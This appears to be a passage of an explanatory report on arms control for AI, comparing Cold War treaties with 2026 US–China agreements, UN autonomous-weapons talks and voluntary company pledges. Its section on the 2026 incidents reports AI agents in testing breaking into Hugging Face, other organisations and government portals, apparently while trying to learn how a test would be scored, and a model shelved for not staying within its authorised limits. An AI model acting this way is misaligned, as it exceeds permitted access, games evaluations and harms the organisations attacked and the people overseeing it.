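A finished model is also hard to control because its *weights*, the numbers set during training, are stored in a file that can be copied. Unlike destroying a missile, deleting a model from one computer does not prove that it is gone. If inspectors discover an illegal training run after copying has begun, they are too late to prevent the harm.

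Better monitoring can also make governments less willing to accept it. Coe and Vaynman found that states refuse inspections that reveal too many other secrets, and Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that AI could make this worse. Data about when chips are running might also reveal how fast a country is developing new models, or which sites do military work. If the inspected state withholds data to protect itself, its rival becomes less certain and asks for more. Politicians who dislike the agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard. In early 1963, during superpower talks on a ban on all nuclear tests, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number was based on seismology, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

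Verifying whether a human or an AI decides a nuclear launch would be nearly impossible, because inspectors would need access to a government's most closely guarded software. States might accept an agreement without verification, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention, because a state would gain little by cheating.

### Would a rival's cheating be tolerable?

Cyrus Vance told the Senate in 1967 that a few hidden bombs in orbit would not matter. Whether a hidden AI project would matter depends on how much advantage a lead in AI would give.

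Those who expect a decisive lead argue that the first country to build AI as capable as its own researchers could use it to make still better AI. That country might gain weapons that others could not resist, an effective defence against nuclear missiles, or economic growth that changed the balance of power. A rival a few months behind might never catch up. If so, even a small chance of cheating could be too much to accept, because being without the technology would be disastrous. The leader might not want an agreement either. Daley points out that a state expecting a lasting monopoly has no reason to give its rivals early warning.

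Fearon doubts that AI could provide such a monopoly over another nuclear power. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that the leading state would need either to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or to stop almost every one the rival launched. Destroying them would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried warheads at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Even a perfect missile shield might fail, because a desperate enemy could smuggle bombs in along drug-trafficking routes. And even a brilliant design for a new weapon would need factories, training and thousands of ordinary decisions before an army could use it.

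Fearon's argument is persuasive about invasion and nuclear attack. He admits he would have no answer to an AI that could manipulate a country's leaders at will, though he thinks nuclear weapons might be a minor worry by then. He takes no position on AI systems that pursue their own aims. If a secret project lost control of a superintelligence, the other side's missiles would not help, because there might be no government left to deter.

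The debate about decisive leads therefore does not resolve MIRI's fear. If superintelligence would destroy everyone, a state has no reason to build it secretly, but it cannot tolerate a rival that underestimates the danger and builds it. A single violation could cause the catastrophe, whereas a violation in orbit would have added only a little to an existing threat. MIRI's draft provides for sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures to disrupt an illegal project. Those measures could start a war, especially if the target had nuclear weapons and denied that the project existed.

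What governments believe about AI may matter as much as the facts. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same collection, warns that a government might attack a rival's AI programme because it expects a decisive breakthrough, even if none is possible. But two governments that both thought Fearon was right could tolerate some cheating and would find it easier to reach an agreement.

The same uncertainty matters less for a ban on AI launch decisions. A rival that secretly automated its launch decisions would increase the risk of accidental war, but a state that responded by automating its own would increase it further. Each state could sensibly keep people in charge whatever the other did, so this option comes closest to Nixon's unilateral renunciation.

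### How many governments would have to agree?

The United States and China lead frontier AI, and MIRI's draft agreement would put them in charge of the council that runs it. But they could not restrain AI development alone for long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea also have a large role because their companies make essential equipment.

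This group is still small compared with the number of countries that could make biological weapons in 1969, mainly because frontier AI needs so many advanced chips. It would grow as that need declined. The nuclear powers are a more stable group, though a rule about launches might eventually have to include all of them.

No one yet knows whether any leader would overrule strong opposition to agree to a halt. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to want one. Eisenhower and Kennedy had to overrule the Joint Chiefs, but neither had to tell some of his country's most valuable companies to abandon their plans.

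### The Outer Space Treaty as a model

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, is more hopeful about the Cold War example. *Lessons from history* (Harding, 2020) argues that the Outer Space Treaty shows rivals can agree on rules for a new technology in a period at least as dangerous as today. Harding sees the treaty's limited scope as a strength. Its drafters could not predict how people would use space and did not try. They wrote a short text on the points they could settle, so that basic rules existed before anyone landed on the Moon.

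She also thinks the usual comparison of AI with nuclear weapons does harm. In an interview summarised in BCG Henderson Institute's *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, she warns that talk of an AI arms race helps create one, because people in an arms race feel free to do anything to win. The Cold War record partly supports her, since Roswell Gilpatric gave much the same reason in 1962 for not building orbital bombs.

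Her example best supports starting with a narrow promise. A ban on AI launch decisions could be as short as Article IV, and governments could agree to it without settling what to do about the rest of AI. Daley's suggestion is also modest. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow some monitoring, but neither would have to stop. Each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

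The Outer Space Treaty is a much weaker precedent for a halt. The superpowers kept the missiles they valued and gave up a weapon their own experts considered inferior. In 1967, only governments could launch rockets, whereas private companies build frontier AI and sell it to millions of civilians. Harding acknowledges that the treaty's drafters did not foresee companies such as SpaceX. Article VI makes each government responsible for what its companies do in space, and an AI treaty could use the same principle. But a state that accepted this responsibility would have to control thousands of engineers and a large part of its economy, not just its armed forces.

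The speed of change is another difficulty. In a Quartz article on Harding's proposal, Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation says fixed rules for AI would probably be wrong or soon out of date, so a treaty would need a body that could revise them. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has needed no revision since 1967, but a limit on computing might have to be lowered every year, and either government could refuse each time.

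## Have governments restrained AI so far?

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement was political, did not define human control, included no means of checking compliance, and did not involve Russia. The United States had already made much the same promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a published statement of nuclear policy, so only China's agreement was new.

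Between then and late November 2026, governments agreed on several other things to do with AI, but none of them is legally binding.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and each government published its own list of results. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about incidents, in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has almost the same text but calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American name can mislead, because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

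Neither list defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Some people have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, which let leaders talk in an emergency but did not restrict any weapons. The new channel could also help in an emergency. If an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese network, a quick message might stop Beijing from treating an accident as an act of war.

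Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped for slightly more, saying on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But in September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had written that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

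### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that "no major military operation" should start without a person involved (quoted in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

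The first promise would cover a drone that picks a single target, but the second might allow the drone to do so as long as a person had ordered the operation. Neither version defines "involvement".

VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to make sure that AI "always remains under human control". The article presents the remark as Xi's own and does not mention military decisions. Trump told reporters that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the Epoch Times asked the White House for more detail and had received no answer by the time it published.

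Bessent was probably describing a real conversation, since his account is close to Xi's public position. His account also suggests that the Trump administration still accepts the promise Biden made about nuclear weapons. But generals in both countries have no written agreement to follow.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised talks on nuclear risks, but set no date. They could have brought Russia into the promise of 2024 by adding a sentence on human control of nuclear launches. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

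Meanwhile, military AI is gaining backers. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, who heads the American defence department, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement in the armed forces, but Congress has not passed them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that the Chinese military also wants AI to speed up its decisions. He expects fatal mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", and wants officials to work out beforehand how such errors could start a war.

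### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. These weapons do not always need frontier AI, so a ban on them would leave most AI development unrestricted.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Before its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil and six other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The parties decide by consensus, so one objection would have been enough to block the proposal.

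Early on 21 November the conference settled for a two-year mandate for a group of government experts to develop "an instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations in October, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

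Governments have at least agreed, for the first time, to write something. But two of the countries with the most to give up are among those that opposed committing to binding rules.

### Voluntary rules for companies

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

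A company could keep every promise in the accord and still train a much more capable model. But the auditors might produce records that inspectors could use if governments ever agreed on a limit.

Another agreement that month discouraged regulation. At a meeting of the G20 group of large economies, ministers endorsed the American "Carolina Principles", which advise governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulators and consider the cost of delaying useful products. The principles are not binding, but China and Russia supported them, according to Eastland in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, told reporters at the meeting that governments should "regulate practical and actual harm, and not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm". That standard would have ruled out the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons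 in orbit, which governments agreed before anybody had put one there.

The American government has used compulsion at least once. In June it temporarily halted two Anthropic models on safety grounds, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report that draws on The Wall Street Journal. A government can therefore halt a frontier model when it wants to, but this halt was brief and affected only one company, and the general policy is still voluntary testing before release.

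| Date | Agreement | Who agreed | Form | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear use | The United States and China | Political statement | Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons |
| September 2026 | Carolina Principles | G20 ministers | Non-binding guidelines | Nothing |
| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China | Separate lists of summit results | Nothing |
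| September 2026 | White House accord | Trump and six companies | Voluntary pledge | Nothing, though it promises controls and audits |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military AI | The United States and China, according to Bessent | Spoken understanding | Major military action without a person involved |
| November 2026 | Mandate on autonomous weapons | Parties to the 1980 convention | Decision to draft an instrument | Nothing yet |

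### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, and it reported another incident in September. OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal and several American government sites, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

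Unlike the warning events of the Cold War, those of 2026 came from the same frontier models that an AI treaty would have to restrict. Nerve gas, a chemical weapon, killed the sheep near Dugway, and Nixon then renounced biological weapons.

The companies responded by stopping some of their work. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended its external cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Press reports differ over which incident prompted this pause. OpenAI also shelved the October release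 of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

### Do the pauses resemble Nixon's renunciation?

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work without waiting for a rival to do the same. They gave up time on their most valuable products, whereas Nixon gave up biological weapons that his officials saw little use for.

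But Nixon meant his renunciation to be permanent, and it did not depend on being ahead of the Soviet Union. OpenAI paused in order to make its models safe enough to continue, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers between its pauses of August and September. A president can also bind his whole government, while a company can bind only itself and can reverse its decision without anyone's approval. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

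A closer match is Kennedy's decision in September 1962 to postpone nuclear tests in space until the astronaut Walter Schirra had landed. He wanted to prevent a particular accident and had not decided to give up the tests.

The pauses give some support to the argument that dangerous AI loses its value to its owner. OpenAI withheld a model partly because it could not rely on the model to stay within its instructions, and few customers would want such a product. But engineers may be able to fix that fault, which would make the model valuable again.

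Some company leaders want more than separate pauses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing outside evaluators in companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Slowing down together would require rivals to agree, and the companies cannot bind those in China.

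### Why Washington and Beijing are not slowing down

Trump's main reason is competition. "Whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters after Shenzhen, according to Frudd. He told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". The same week, he told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The statements are compatible if he means light rules that each country sets for itself, which the Carolina Principles also recommend.

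Bessent also gave a defensive reason, telling CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best protection is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the summer's break-ins by American models at Hugging Face and the organisations that Anthropic reported. The second is more plausible, because a defender with weaker AI than the attacker might miss an attack. But the same reasoning would justify each new model as long as a rival was building one.

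China talks more about control. In September Xi told Trump that their two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). But keeping AI under control need not mean developing it more slowly, and no published account of these meetings reports Xi proposing a halt.

Beijing's objections to American policy help explain why. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework for AI and warned that monopoly and restrictions would make AI "an exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Chinese public spending on AI was expected to exceed 400 billion yuan, about $56 billion, that year (Cairns 2025, *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone*). Shortly before the G20 meeting in September 2026, a social media account linked to Chinese state television accused the United States of using safety limits to control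 the technology, according to Eastland.

China therefore has a reason to distrust a freeze, which would leave the United States ahead. The Soviet Union faced the same problem in 1970, when Nixon proposed a ban on testing multiple warheads after the United States had tested its own. American export controls probably add to the distrust. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Such controls may slow Chinese AI, but they are not arms restraint, because the United States gives up none of its own AI.

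### Which step has AI reached?

The American statement on orbital bombs came in September 1962. The UN resolution followed 13 months later, and the treaty more than four years after the statement.

The United States and China took the first of these steps toward a rule on nuclear launch in November 2024, when they stated their intention, but no unanimous resolution has followed. At the pace of the 1960s, the resolution would have come by the end of 2025, and a treaty would follow in the spring of 2029. Bessent's broader understanding on military AI has not quite reached the first step, because only one side has described it in public and neither has published a text.

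In 1963 the superpowers agreed on the main point between themselves before the General Assembly voted, so the resolution recorded what they were already willing to do. On autonomous weapons, by contrast, a large majority called for negotiations in 2026 before the leading military powers had accepted binding rules. The vote puts pressure on those powers, but they may not agree.

Neither government has taken the first step toward restraining more capable frontier AI, or superintelligence in the strict sense. Some politicians want restraint. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA. The US administration says it intends to stay ahead.

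G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*. They will consider the Carolina Principles for formal adoption, and Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year there.
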